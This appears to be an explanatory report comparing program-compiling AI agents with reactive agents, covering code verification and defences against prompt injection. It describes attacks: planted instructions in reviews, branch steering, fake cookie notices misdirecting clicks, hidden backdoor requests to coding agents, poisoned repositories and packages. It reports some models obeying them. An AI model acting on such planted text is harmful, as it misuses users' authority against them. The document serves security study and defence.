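The plans cost $0.36 in total, compared with $2.14 for GPT-4.1's programs and $18.39 for Claude's. GPT-4.1's results also varied at temperature zero, with 42 of the 50 database tasks solved in one run and 38 in the next.

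PlanCompiler's lead would probably be smaller in practice, because Harikumar built the benchmark around the operations in PlanCompiler's library. About 45% of GPT-4.1's failures came from giving a column a name like "total" or "frequency" when the test required "count", the name PlanCompiler's counting operation always uses. If the task descriptions didn't specify the name, many of those programs may have been usable. Accepting any name would raise GPT-4.1's score to roughly 246 and PlanCompiler's to 291. Another 27% of GPT-4.1's failures involved outdated or non-existent library functions. Most of these would raise an error as soon as the program ran, and a developer could return the error to the model for repair, but the benchmark didn't allow repairs.

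Chow and colleagues got the opposite result with their web agent, Baya. In an early version, the model wrote a JSON plan that listed the website operations, their settings and their order, and a fixed engine carried it out. In the current version, the model writes Python. The table shows the share of tasks completed with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Website | JSON plan | Python program |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 83.1% | 92.9% |
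| Online shop | 49.1% | 71.3% |
| Shop administration | 53.3% | 81.3% |
| Discussion forum | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| Average | 66.9% | 82.4% |

Python also did better on every site with the two other models that Chow and colleagues tried. The engine could filter, loop, branch and extract values, which was nearly enough for the forum. Shop tasks often require a program to build nested requests, look up identifiers, go through many pages of results and rank them. A model can write any of these steps in Python, but it can put them in a plan only if the engine supports them. Some of the gain may have come from more testing and repair, since the Python version used almost seven times as many tokens and took four times as long per task.

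The two results are compatible. PlanCompiler already had the operations its tasks needed, whereas the web tasks often called for steps that were awkward or impossible to express in Baya's plans. Baya's Python was also more restricted than the programs in Harikumar's comparison, because it could reach the website only through documented functions and Baya tested it before use. A plan seems best when a known list of operations covers the work, as it might for monthly reports from the same tables. If developers must keep adding operations, Python that calls tested functions is probably the better choice.

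### What each check can catch

Trooskens and colleagues put every program through four checks. The table lists faults that a model could introduce in the filter for beginner-friendly machine learning courses.

| Check | Method | Example of a fault it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Scanners search the code for known dangerous patterns, though they miss some | The code pastes the user's words into a database query |
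| Syntax | Tools check the code's grammar, names and types without running it | The code refers to `TERM`, but the list's name is `TERMS` |
| Execution | The program runs on test inputs in a sandbox, away from real systems | The code looks for a column named "subjct" |
| Accuracy | Software compares the program's outputs with the correct ones | The filter accepts "HTML Basics" as a machine learning course |

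Only the accuracy check compares a program's output with the expected output. Trooskens and colleagues tried the checks on 400 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which require a system to choose the right function for a request and fill in its arguments. All 400 programs passed the syntax and execution checks, but 16 returned wrong values, which only the accuracy check found. Trooskens and colleagues call the other 384 programs 100% reliable, but that result is almost automatic if they used the same expected outputs to select the programs and to judge whether they were right.

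A program that runs without errors may still be wrong, because a computer reports an error only when it can't carry out an instruction. Of PlanCompiler's 22 failures, the plan checks stopped 9 before any code ran. The other 13 programs finished normally but named a column `COUNT(*)` instead of `count`. Another program that looks for `count` would fail, though a person reading the file might not care.

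Chow and colleagues describe a more serious case. They asked a reactive agent how many orders a customer had completed in the past four months and how much they had spent. The agent's query specified the status and the dates but not the customer, so the agent reported another customer's figures with no sign of an error.

An accuracy check can also be too narrow. Harikumar's tests cover a file's existence, column names, number of rows and the sort order of a column, as well as any printed text, but generally not the values in the file. At first they didn't cover the sort order either, so a program that sorted from lowest to highest could pass when the task required the reverse. Harikumar added a test for the order and made the sort direction a required setting. Comparing the whole output with the correct one is safer where possible.

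### How much a clean test run proves

Suppose a program gives wrong answers on a share $p$ of inputs. The chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate after a run with no failures:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$, rounded. For 70 tests, the exact bound is 4.2%, which Suzuki also reports, and the shortcut gives 4.3%.

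| Tests passed, with no failures | Upper bound on the error rate | Possible wrong results in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 75 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The program's actual error rate may be much lower than the bound. But a company that processes 10,000 invoices a month and has tested the program on 30 can't rule out a thousand mistakes a month. If one of 400 tests fails, the bound rises to about 1.2%.

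The tests have to be independent and resemble the real inputs. Testing a program on thirty invoices with the same supplier's layout shows little about whether it can handle other suppliers' invoices. Random tests can also miss rare inputs. A kind of invoice that makes up one in 1,000 has a 67% chance of not appearing among 400 random tests, so a program could get every such invoice wrong and still pass. It makes sense to add separate tests for rare cases where a mistake would be expensive.

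Tests that guided the writing or choice of a program don't count towards $n$. Suppose a model writes 20 programs, each wrong on 10% of inputs, and their errors are unrelated. Each program has a 4% chance of passing all 30 tests, but the chance that at least one passes is 58%. A developer who regenerates the code until the tests pass runs a similar risk of accepting a faulty program, and so needs the hidden cases for the final test. For the same reason, a developer who repairs the program after it fails on the hidden cases needs new ones.

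In Trooskens and colleagues' test, their system generated a correct program 96% of the time. This pass rate doesn't measure how often any one program makes errors, so each program needs its own tests.

The error bound no longer holds if the inputs drift. If a supplier changes its invoice layout in March, the bound from January's tests doesn't apply to the March invoices, even though the program is the same.

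### Testing against a simulated service

A program that places orders or posts messages can't safely be tested on the real service first, so Baya starts by testing its programs on simulated responses, called mocks. The tests check that the program sends the right request, stops with an error if the website refuses it, and takes identifiers from the website's responses instead of using hard-coded ones. They also cover empty results, missing fields and unreadable dates.

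Mocks can't reveal requirements that the documentation leaves out. In an example from Chow and colleagues, the documentation for adding clothing to a wishlist marks the quantity as optional, but the real website returns an error without it. The model writes both the program and the mocks from this documentation, so the program omits the quantity and the tests pass. The mistake is discovered only when the live request fails, and Baya then allows up to three rewrites.

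This helps only if the website reports a failure. If a search returns the wrong items in the right format, nothing triggers Baya to rewrite the program. Repairs are also risky when a program stops halfway. If it has created an order and then fails to add the delivery address, running the corrected version from the beginning could create a second order. A developer can reduce these risks by running the program on a test account first. The real responses from those runs can replace the model's guesses in later tests.

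### Mistakes in the specification

A program can pass every check and still be wrong because the specification is wrong. In the insurance example, the program approves a drug for a patient without diabetes if their BMI is at least 30 and other treatments have failed. Suppose the insurer also covers patients with a BMI of 27 or more who have high blood pressure, but whoever wrote the specification forgot this. The program would then deny patients who should be covered. If the expected outputs were also worked out from the specification, the accuracy check would miss the mistake. A formal proof would miss it too, because it would show only that the code meets the specification.

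Trooskens and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, which relies on people describing their work accurately, something that often takes several attempts. The best protection is to get the expected outputs from a source other than the specification, such as decisions that experienced staff made before anyone wrote it. Whenever the program's output differs from a past decision, somebody has to work out whether the code, the specification or the decision was wrong. Running the program alongside the staff for a few weeks, without anyone acting on its answers, can also reveal cases that the specification doesn't cover.

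## What a fixed program does against prompt injection

A program that passed every test before release can still receive input that somebody wrote to manipulate it. If a model wrote the program before reading any such input, the input can't add operations to the program, but it can still cause wrong results.

### Why a reactive agent is exposed

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a reactive agent to delete spam reviews. The software puts the reviews in the prompt next to the owner's request, the model picks an action, and the software carries it out with the owner's login.

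Anyone who can post a review can attack this agent. If a review contains an instruction to export the customer list, the model reads it while choosing an action, and the software can't tell whether that action came from the owner's request or from the review. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, because an outsider tricks a program into misusing authority that somebody else gave it.

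Replacing mouse clicks with documented operations doesn't solve prompt injection. As Piet and colleagues point out, every call can be valid and work as documented while the sequence serves the attacker. Writing a plan in ordinary language first doesn't solve it either if a model still reads the live page to decide how to carry out each step.

Newer models resist some attacks well. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark whose attacker adapts to the agent, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 engaged with at most 5.4% of attacks that used pop-ups, distractions and similar changes to the page. But direct prompt injection achieved the attacker's goal about a third of the time against each model.

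### What planted text can do to a fixed program

Now suppose that a model writes this program before reading any reviews:

```python
for review in shop.get_reviews():
    label = ask_model("Is this review spam?", review.text,
                      options=["spam", "genuine"])
    if label == "spam":
        shop.delete_review(review.id)
```

The program treats the text of each review only as the value of a variable, and it accepts only two replies from the model call that reads the review. A review therefore cannot hijack the program's control flow. For example, no review can make the program export the customer list, because no line of the program does that.

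An attacker can still manipulate the outcome. A spammer could word a review so that the model labels it "genuine", and the review would stay on the site. The spammer would find it harder to get a competitor's reviews deleted, because the program labels each review in a separate call. If it put all the reviews in one prompt, a single planted instruction could change every label.

Piet and colleagues compare hijacking to running arbitrary code on a computer, and manipulation to corrupting the data a program uses. They treat ordinary deception as a separate problem. Fake five-star ratings can mislead a program that sorts products by rating, but they would mislead a human shopper too.

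The protection depends on the program never treating a value as an instruction. Piet and colleagues therefore propose an interpreter that disables functions such as Python's `eval`, which runs text as code. If a program passed each review to another agent and did whatever that agent suggested, it would recreate the reactive loop.

The damage also depends on which operations the program contains. The spam program can at worst delete the wrong reviews, but a program that pays invoices can send money to the wrong account using only the operations it already has.

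### CaMeL and its origins

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models, one that can act but never reads untrusted text and another that reads untrusted text but cannot act. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, built on this idea by having the first model write a program. Girrens and Wang (2026) explain in *SPA* that CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before a tool runs, CaMeL checks these records against that tool's policy, which might require that an account number come from a trusted source.

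CaMeL showed that this approach could work for agents with a small set of well-defined tools. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo, where each tool has a name and a clear purpose, such as sending an email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programs for those tasks are short, averaging 4.9 tool calls and about 52 lines of code. Applying the approach to websites takes more work because most of them don't offer such tools.

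### How Baya separates writing the program from running it

Chow and colleagues built the missing tools by hand for their web agent, Baya. They gave every operation a contract that lists its input and output types, any preconditions, its effects on the website and possible errors. For example, the product search takes a query and returns each product's name, price, rating and stock status, and its contract states that it changes nothing on the site.

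Some operations use the website's own API. Where the API lacks a function, such as voting on a forum post, a fixed script operates the page through a browser. GitLab's API alone has 1,028 operations, too many to describe in one prompt, so the model searches a short catalogue and opens the full descriptions of only the operations it might use.

Baya then uses two separate processes:

| | Compile process | Run process |
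|---|---|---|
| Information it receives | The request, the account name, the starting page's path and the interface documentation | The finished program and live data from the website |
| Access to the website | None, and no passwords | Yes, with the user's login |
| Use of a model | To write and test the program | None, or narrow calls that return a value |
| Output | A program and its tests | An answer or a restricted error report |

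The operating system enforces this separation, so it doesn't depend on the model following its prompt. The compile process has no network access or memory of earlier tasks, and it can write only to the folder for the current task. If it could read the live site, the model would again be reading untrusted text while deciding what to do.

Only 13 of the 627 programs contained a narrow call, and 11 (1.8% of all programs) made it at run time. Seven of those 11 were for the online shop, three for the forum and one for shop administration. In the other 616 runs, no model read website content while the program ran, so planted instructions had no model to mislead. A misleading product title could still cause a false text match in the code.

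### Success on ordinary tasks

Chow and colleagues compared Baya with two reactive agents on 581 WebArena tasks. One of these agents could use both a browser and Baya's website interface, and the other had only a browser. Success varied by website, and the forum had a large effect on the totals:

| Model | Baya | Reactive, with interface | Reactive, browser only | Baya, without the forum | Reactive with interface, without the forum |
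|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.9% | 59.0% | 52.3% | 81.5% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.5% | 70.7% | 50.9% | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.8% | 70.4% | 62.0% | 70.5% | 76.4% |

Baya did best overall with every model. On the forum, it beat both reactive agents by at least 39 percentage points. Without the 106 forum tasks, the reactive agent with the interface was slightly ahead of Baya with Gemini and about six points ahead with GPT-5.6 Luna. That agent did especially well on shop administration, where it completed 86.0% of tasks with Gemini and 89.3% with GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 70.7% and 78.7% for Baya.

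Some tasks are easier in a browser. To repeat an old order, a reactive agent can open the order history and click "Reorder". Baya's program has to find the customer's orders, identify which item the user means, create a cart, add the item, supply the addresses and submit the order. A mistake in any of these steps can make the task fail.

The comparison doesn't show how much of Baya's lead comes from compiling. Baya ran inside coding tools such as Claude Code and could test and repair its programs, while the reactive agents called the models directly and had at most 30 steps. Chow and colleagues also left out the 31 tasks that involve more than one site. Still, the results suggest that a fixed program can be secure against hijacking without completing fewer tasks, at least when someone has built a good interface.

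### Results on the WASP attacks

WASP is a security benchmark that plants instructions in copies of GitLab and a forum. It has 12 attacker goals on GitLab and 9 on the forum. Chow and colleagues paired each goal with two ordinary user tasks and two formats for the planted text, which gives 84 attack instances. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes the two formats as plain text and web addresses.

WASP measures success in two ways, which *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) explains. The intermediate rate counts cases where the agent gets diverted towards the attacker's goal at any point, and the end-to-end rate counts only cases where it completes the goal. The intermediate rates were:

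| Model | Website | Baya | Reactive, with interface | Reactive, browser only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GitLab | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Forum | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GitLab | 0% | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Forum | 0% | 52.8% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | GitLab | 0% | 2.1% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Forum | 0% | 36.1% | 50.0% |
| Average | | 0% | 16.2% | 25.5% |

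Completed attacks were much rarer than these averages might suggest. The reactive agents completed none in 11 of the 12 combinations of agent, model and website. In the remaining one, DeepSeek with the interface on the forum, they completed 2 of 36 (5.6%). *ANGLER* also found that pop-ups diverted agents 52.4% of the time but achieved the attacker's goal only 17.1% of the time.

With Claude, the reactive agent that had the interface resisted every attack, just as Baya did. It also completed 91.7% of the ordinary forum tasks in this benchmark, compared with Baya's 61.1%. With DeepSeek on GitLab, Baya completed 50.0% of the ordinary tasks, while the reactive agents completed 77.7% and 92.0%. For someone who uses Claude with a good interface on these two sites, the reason to switch to Baya is therefore its design, since the WASP results alone don't justify switching.

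#### What 84 attacks can show

None of the 84 WASP attacks succeeded against Baya, but they share 21 attacker goals, so they are not independent samples of the attacks it would face. Treating each goal as one test puts the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate at 13%, compared with 3.5% if all 84 were independent. Both bounds hold only if future attacks resemble those in WASP, whereas a real attacker can keep changing an attack until it works.

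WASP's attacks are also weak by current standards. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original versions no longer succeed against recent models. In *MUZZLE* (2026), attacks automatically adapted to their targets succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 20% for WASP's fixed templates. *ceLLMate* (2025) puts a browser security layer through a harder test, which assumes that the attacker has already taken over the agent. A script tried to carry out 12 of WASP's GitLab goals, and the layer blocked all 12.

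WASP also provides little evidence about narrow model calls, because its ordinary GitLab tasks are to upvote an issue or post a fixed comment on it, and a program can do either without reading the planted text. It does not measure outcome manipulation, which Chow and colleagues exclude from Baya's security goals.

The 84 attacks are therefore mainly a check on Baya's implementation. They could have revealed a leak between the two processes, but they didn't. The stronger claim, that planted text can't add operations, follows from the design and also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. It holds as long as the compiler never receives untrusted text, the interpreter runs only the program, and every operation does what its documentation says.

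### Error messages as a route back to the compiler

Baya's repair process may be an exception to the separation, because it gives the model an error report from a run on the live website. For example, if the report shows that "category" is not a valid search filter, the model can use a different one.

Suppose a program reads a product's title and uses it in a second search, and the website replies "No results for" followed by the title. If the seller put instructions in the title, they would reach the model while it is writing new code. Such instructions could only make a narrow model call return a false value, but a model writing code can use any operation in the interface, so the seller could hijack the program.

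Chow and colleagues prohibit such messages. An operation may report that a field is missing or has the wrong name, but it may not repeat anything that came from website content. They exclude violations of this rule from the attacks that Baya must resist. But their sample error report includes the body of the website's response, and including it is safe only if the website follows the rule too. Many sites repeat search terms or form entries in their error messages.

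A stricter interface could return only documented field names and an error code from a fixed list. An attacker might still trigger an error and force a rewrite, but couldn't choose the text that the compiler reads.

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, closes the route completely. The model plans once per request, and any failure ends the request without returning information to the model. This is safer, but a small mistake that Baya could repair makes the whole task fail in SPA.

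### Trust in the interface

A false description of an operation is more dangerous than a false review, because the compiler uses the description to choose what the program will do. An attacker might corrupt a description while a developer is building the interface, or an outside supplier could provide a tool with a misleading one.

SPA has an optional mode that hides tool descriptions from the planner. The model invents tools for the task using only the user's request, and a separate step matches them to the installed ones. Matching failed in about 75% of runs, and the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 14.1%. Hiding the descriptions this way probably lowers task completion too much for most uses.

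Another approach is to have a person approve each description, as *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) proposes. Its system, COBRA, stores a digital fingerprint of the approved text and requests a new approval if the text changes. This detects later changes but not a lie in the approved text.

COBRA also cannot detect a tool that secretly does something other than what its description says. In 13 of 1,223 attacks from a published collection, the harmful call was identical to the legitimate one, and they differed only in what the server did afterwards.

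Website owners are in the best position to provide reliable descriptions. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents use a shared set of documented website functions, which could state the conditions before and after each action. Agent developers would then have less to build, but they would still have to trust whoever wrote the functions.

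### False values in a correct plan

Girrens and Wang describe an agent that stores the details of an invoice on Monday. On Tuesday, the user tells it to pay the invoice. If an attacker has changed the account number on the invoice, the agent can follow the right steps and still send the money to the attacker. The invoice doesn't have to contain any instructions, so software that searches for suspicious commands would find nothing.

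SPA guards against this by assigning every value a level of trust. Anything derived from an untrusted value is also untrusted, including a model's summary of it. The same applies to any action inside an `if` statement whose condition uses an untrusted value. SPA rejects a program before it runs if an untrusted value could affect a tool that requires trusted input.

On AgentDojo, these checks reduced successful attacks from 4 in 949 to none, but they also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of this loss came from blocking legitimate plans, because users often want an agent to act on information from outside. Someone who asks an agent to pay an invoice, for example, usually expects it to use the account number on the invoice. Girrens and Wang used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano. A stronger model might complete more tasks, but the same checks would still restrict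 it.

More specific rules should reduce the loss. A payment program could copy the description from the invoice but take the account number from the company's supplier records. If the supplier is new, a person could confirm the number by phone. Girrens and Wang suggest rules for individual arguments as future work but have not tested them.

### Choosing the wrong branch

An attacker can also influence which branch a program takes. If the program approves a software change when a narrow model call judges the change to be sound, text planted in the code could lead the model to give that verdict. The user allowed the program to approve changes but didn't want this one approved. Foerster and colleagues call this kind of attack branch steering.

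Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark of such attacks, some of which change a value or destination within a branch. Fixing the plan made almost no difference in the 74 cases that both existing systems could run. The attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against a reactive agent and 87.8% against CaMeL-NOVA, which follows a fixed plan with many branches. The researchers designed the tasks to test this weakness, so these percentages don't estimate how often real tasks are vulnerable. Both systems also used a fairly small model to read the screen.

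COBRA adds limits to each branch before the agent reads any untrusted content. If the user asks for a delivery to a particular warehouse, the delivery branch accepts only that address. Separate software checks every outgoing request against these limits. If the user hasn't given an essential value and no trusted source can supply it, COBRA prompts the user for it before starting.

COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the full benchmark and wrongly blocked a legitimate action in 4 of 138 ordinary runs. However, a model writes the limits, and when Zingrillo and colleagues compared 30 sets of them with their own, one was too strict and one was too loose.

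The limits need to cover individual operations as well as permitted websites. In another test, 14 attacks used a forbidden operation on a permitted site. All 14 succeeded when COBRA checked only the site's address, and none did when it also had a description of the site's operations.

Even detailed limits can't ensure that a narrow model call gives the right answer. COBRA can ensure that a program approves only the software change the user named, but not that the change is sound. If the program may post any text, COBRA also can't determine whether a comment is offensive. It makes sense for a person to review such decisions when a mistake would be serious.

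### When the program has to read the screen

In Baya, the operation for deleting a review always does the same thing. Many desktop programs offer no such operations, so an agent has to click on the screen. A click at the same position might open a file in one window and delete it in another.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to graphical interfaces in CaMeL-NOVA. A model writes the whole plan without seeing the screen. While the plan runs, a separate vision model finds buttons and reports their positions. The plan therefore fixes the instruction to click, but the click's target depends on the reported position, which an attacker can influence.

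For example, many plans include a step that closes a website's cookie notice. An attacker could buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. If the vision model returns the advertisement's position, the planned click opens the attacker's website. The attacker doesn't need to know much about the user's task, because cookie notices are common.

Zingrillo and colleagues' results suggest that this weakness can undo the main benefit of a fixed plan. Attacks intended to cause an action outside the plan succeeded 89% of the time against CaMeL-NOVA, the same rate as against the reactive agent. The paper doesn't explain these cases individually, but a misdirected click can have an effect that isn't in the plan.

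Foerster and colleagues tried two defences. The first compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying code, which stopped the attack when the advertisement was simple but not when it included code of its own. The second used another model to check the answer. That model had trouble telling fake cookie notices from real ones, and an attack that subtly altered the image also worked against it.

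Planning without seeing the screen also makes tasks harder. The plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, and about half of their steps covered situations that didn't arise in a given run. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete as a reactive agent, CaMeL-NOVA completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five. Extra attempts help only if a failed one does no lasting harm and someone can tell which attempt worked.

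Newer models may narrow the gap. With Claude Sonnet 5 and up to five attempts, COBRA completed 140 of 361 tasks, compared with 184 for a reactive agent. COBRA could use named tools for some of these tasks, which also avoids misdirected clicks.

### Hiding untrusted text from a reactive agent

Nikolić and colleagues keep the reactive loop but hide the parts of a page that outsiders can write. Their method, untrusted content masking, replaces each review or comment with a labelled placeholder. The agent can still see the menus, buttons and layout.

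When the agent needs information from a hidden region, it sends a question to a separate model that has no tools. The answer must be true or false, a number, a date or one of at most ten listed options. To find spam, the agent could ask about each review in turn without reading any of the text.

This method needs less preparation than Baya. Nikolić and colleagues wrote 15 to 30 labelling rules by hand for each of GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com, instead of building a complete set of operations. The agent can also react to unexpected pages, for example by changing a search that returns nothing. In their tests on ten specially built websites, it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost.

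With masking, however, the agent still chooses each action as it runs, after receiving answers that an attacker may have influenced. The attacker can't send the agent a new instruction, but a false answer can still lead it to the wrong item. Suppose the agent must invite someone to a project whose name is hidden. It asks about each project in turn and stops at the first "yes", which could come from an attacker's project. Nikolić and colleagues suggest checking every candidate and treating more than one "yes" as a warning.

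Some tasks also need text that the restricted answers can't include. On GitLab, 4 of 41 task types required names, email addresses or file contents. The agent could complete these only after a user approved the text, which is safe only if the user notices anything malicious.

The protection depends on labelling every untrusted region correctly. Nikolić and colleagues strengthened WASP's attacks and tested them on Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time without a defence and never with masking. When the researchers left the region containing the attack visible, the success rate rose to 6%. A model that writes the labels could easily make this kind of mistake. In their tests, a model missed 5.8% of the groups of untrusted elements on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab, but none on Reddit.

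Chow and colleagues compared masking with Baya on 154 ordinary GitLab tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Baya completed 92.9% and masking 75.3%. Both resisted all 48 WASP attacks on GitLab, but the unprotected Claude agents did too, so that result can't show which method is safer. Baya seems the better choice where a full interface exists and the steps are known in advance. Masking is worth considering when the agent has to explore a site, if somebody keeps the labels up to date.

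## Security flaws that enter when the code is generated

Planted text cannot change the control flow of a fixed program, but the code itself may contain a security flaw from the start. Every run repeats the flaw, so an attacker who discovers it can keep using it. However, scanners and people can examine the code before release, and one repair protects every later run. Moving a model out of run time therefore moves part of the attack surface to compile time, when the model may write insecure code unprompted, name a malicious software package, or follow hostile text that it reads while writing.

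### Vulnerable code that passes its tests

Suppose a help desk's program writes the subject of each ticket to a log file, one entry per line. If the code doesn't remove line breaks, a customer can forge a log entry by putting a line break in a subject line. The program still sorts every ticket correctly, so testing its answers doesn't reveal the flaw.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models write flaws of this kind by giving 32 models 119 short programming tasks in five languages. Each model attempted every task 100 times, producing 380,800 programs in total. The tasks involved risky operations, such as writing to a log or checking a digital signature, but the prompts didn't mention security. One set of tests checked whether each program worked, and another ran it on an input designed to trigger the flaw.

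Between 13% and 28% of the programs generated by the newest flagship model from each of seven companies worked but were insecure. The table shows results for two of the companies over three model generations. The figures for older models are approximate because they come from the reported differences between generations.

| Company | Oldest model | Middle model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 30% | GPT-5: 10% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 13% |
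| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 31% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 24% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 28% |

Google's models improved more than this suggests. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more working programs, and the share of programs that both worked and passed the security test rose from about 38% to 66%. In all seven families, the newest model wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the oldest did.

But progress varied by type of flaw. Nearly every model, old or new, wrote code that left log entries open to forgery. The newest flagship models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek also introduced a weakness that earlier versions had avoided. Their code treated a user's search text as a pattern to interpret, which lets an attacker submit a pattern that ties up the computer. A developer who switches to a newer model should rerun the security tests on its code.

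These percentages apply to risky operations, so they overstate the danger for many compiled programs. The filter for beginner-friendly courses only compares strings, which gives an attacker little to exploit. A program that uses outsiders' text to build database queries, open files or write web pages is much closer to what the researchers tested.

The choice of library can matter more than the choice of model. On a task to verify a signed login token, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the working Python programs. The Python library won't read a token unless the program specifies the signature algorithm, so almost every program specified one. A developer can similarly build safe behavior into a template, for example by supplying a database function that always keeps the user's text separate from the query.

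In eight of the nine comparisons with a significant difference, the smaller model wrote less secure code. A reusable program needs the model only at compile time, so paying for a stronger one should add little to the total cost.

### Invented and malicious packages

Most programs use packages, which are code that other people have published in registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes name a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can query the models to find such a name, then publish malware under it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

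Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. In a 2024 study that used the same questions, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and the lowest rate for any model was 3.6%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the new test, had a rate of 4.8%, which is much better than the earlier open models. The commercial models hardly improved.

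The tests took place in April 2026, and none of the models could look up names in a registry. A coding agent that checks each name would probably do better.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models, although the registries block some of these names. Attackers don't seem to have exploited invented names much. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (about 1%) appeared in a registry within six months, and Churilov confirmed malware in one of them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

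Checking that a suggested package exists doesn't show that it is safe. In a test of small, locally run models, *Names Can Hurt* (2026) flagged 179 of 823 package suggestions. About half of the flagged names didn't exist. The rest were registered, so an existence check would have passed them, but they had suspicious descriptions or histories. Some of these may be harmless.

An attack can begin before anyone runs the finished program. *PackMonitor* (2026) notes that a coding agent that installs a malicious package can run the attacker's code on its own machine, which may expose data or give access to other systems. Reviewing the program afterwards is too late to prevent this.

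The safest program uses no outside packages. Chow and colleagues restrict Baya's programs to Python's standard library and the documented website operations. When a program needs packages, a developer can limit the model to an approved list and pin each dependency. Pinning means recording the exact version and a fingerprint of its files, so that the installer rejects anything else. This stops an attacker from substituting a new version later, but a package that was already malicious when it was pinned stays in the program. Someone therefore has to check each package before pinning it, and update the pinned version when the package's maintainers fix a flaw.

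### Hostile text that the model reads while writing

A coding agent often reads documentation, existing code and bug reports before it writes code, and outsiders can write some of this material. If they hide instructions in it and the agent follows them, the resulting flaw can remain in the program long after the text is gone.

On September 10, 2026, somebody posted a feature request to a small GitHub project called Kings Herald with hidden instructions for coding agents to add a backdoor, a secret way into a program. The instructions included a suggestion to disguise the beneficiary's name in the code in case somebody reviewed it. GitHub doesn't display text hidden this way, but an agent that reads the raw request receives all of it.

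Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, discovered this request while searching 142.7 million issues, code submissions and comments for hidden text. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. The search doesn't show whether any agent obeyed, and it excludes attacks written in visible text. Over half of the 43 attacks targeted agents that sort bug reports, review code or run automated checks, so attempts to corrupt newly written programs are even rarer.

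Nakibly and Babo tested the attacks by replaying them against five models with simulated tools. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never complied. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, complied with 8 of the 43 attacks (19%). Removing the hidden comments stopped all eight, though this wouldn't stop attacks written in visible text. Each model answered each attack only once, but a determined attacker would try again.

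#### Poisoned projects and documentation

An agent can also do harm without being told to. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted malicious scripts in copies of 20 real software projects, and gave ordinary tasks to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4. An attack counted as successful if a secret stored on the agent's machine reached a server the researchers controlled.

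| Job | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

Running tests was the most dangerous task because the agent had to run the test file that contained the malicious script. Adding written security rules made the agent warn the user more often but didn't clearly reduce successful attacks. The warning often came after the script had run.

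Attackers can also introduce flaws through the documentation or code examples a model retrieves. Ye, Su and Qian (2025) showed in *ImportSnare* that poisoned manuals can lead a model to recommend a malicious package. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) tested a system that looks up code examples before writing code. One poisoned example per targeted request was enough to produce vulnerable code, even though poisoned examples made up less than 0.7% of the collection.

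The sample data in a compile-time prompt can carry an attack too. Dong and Wang show the model a few rows from each table when it compiles a join, and the model that writes programs to grade search results first reads five passages from the collection. If customers or strangers wrote this data, the model is reading untrusted text. Column names and types are often enough to generate the program, and a developer can make up sample rows when they aren't.

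#### Whether newer models resist better

Models have become much better at resisting planted instructions. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports tests in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios against models using extended reasoning.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
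| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, with a detector checking what it reads | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |

The success rate per attempt fell by more than 90%, but without a detector, a persistent attacker still succeeded at least once in about a third of the scenarios. The attacker had learned its methods on earlier models, so one trained against Opus 5 might do better.

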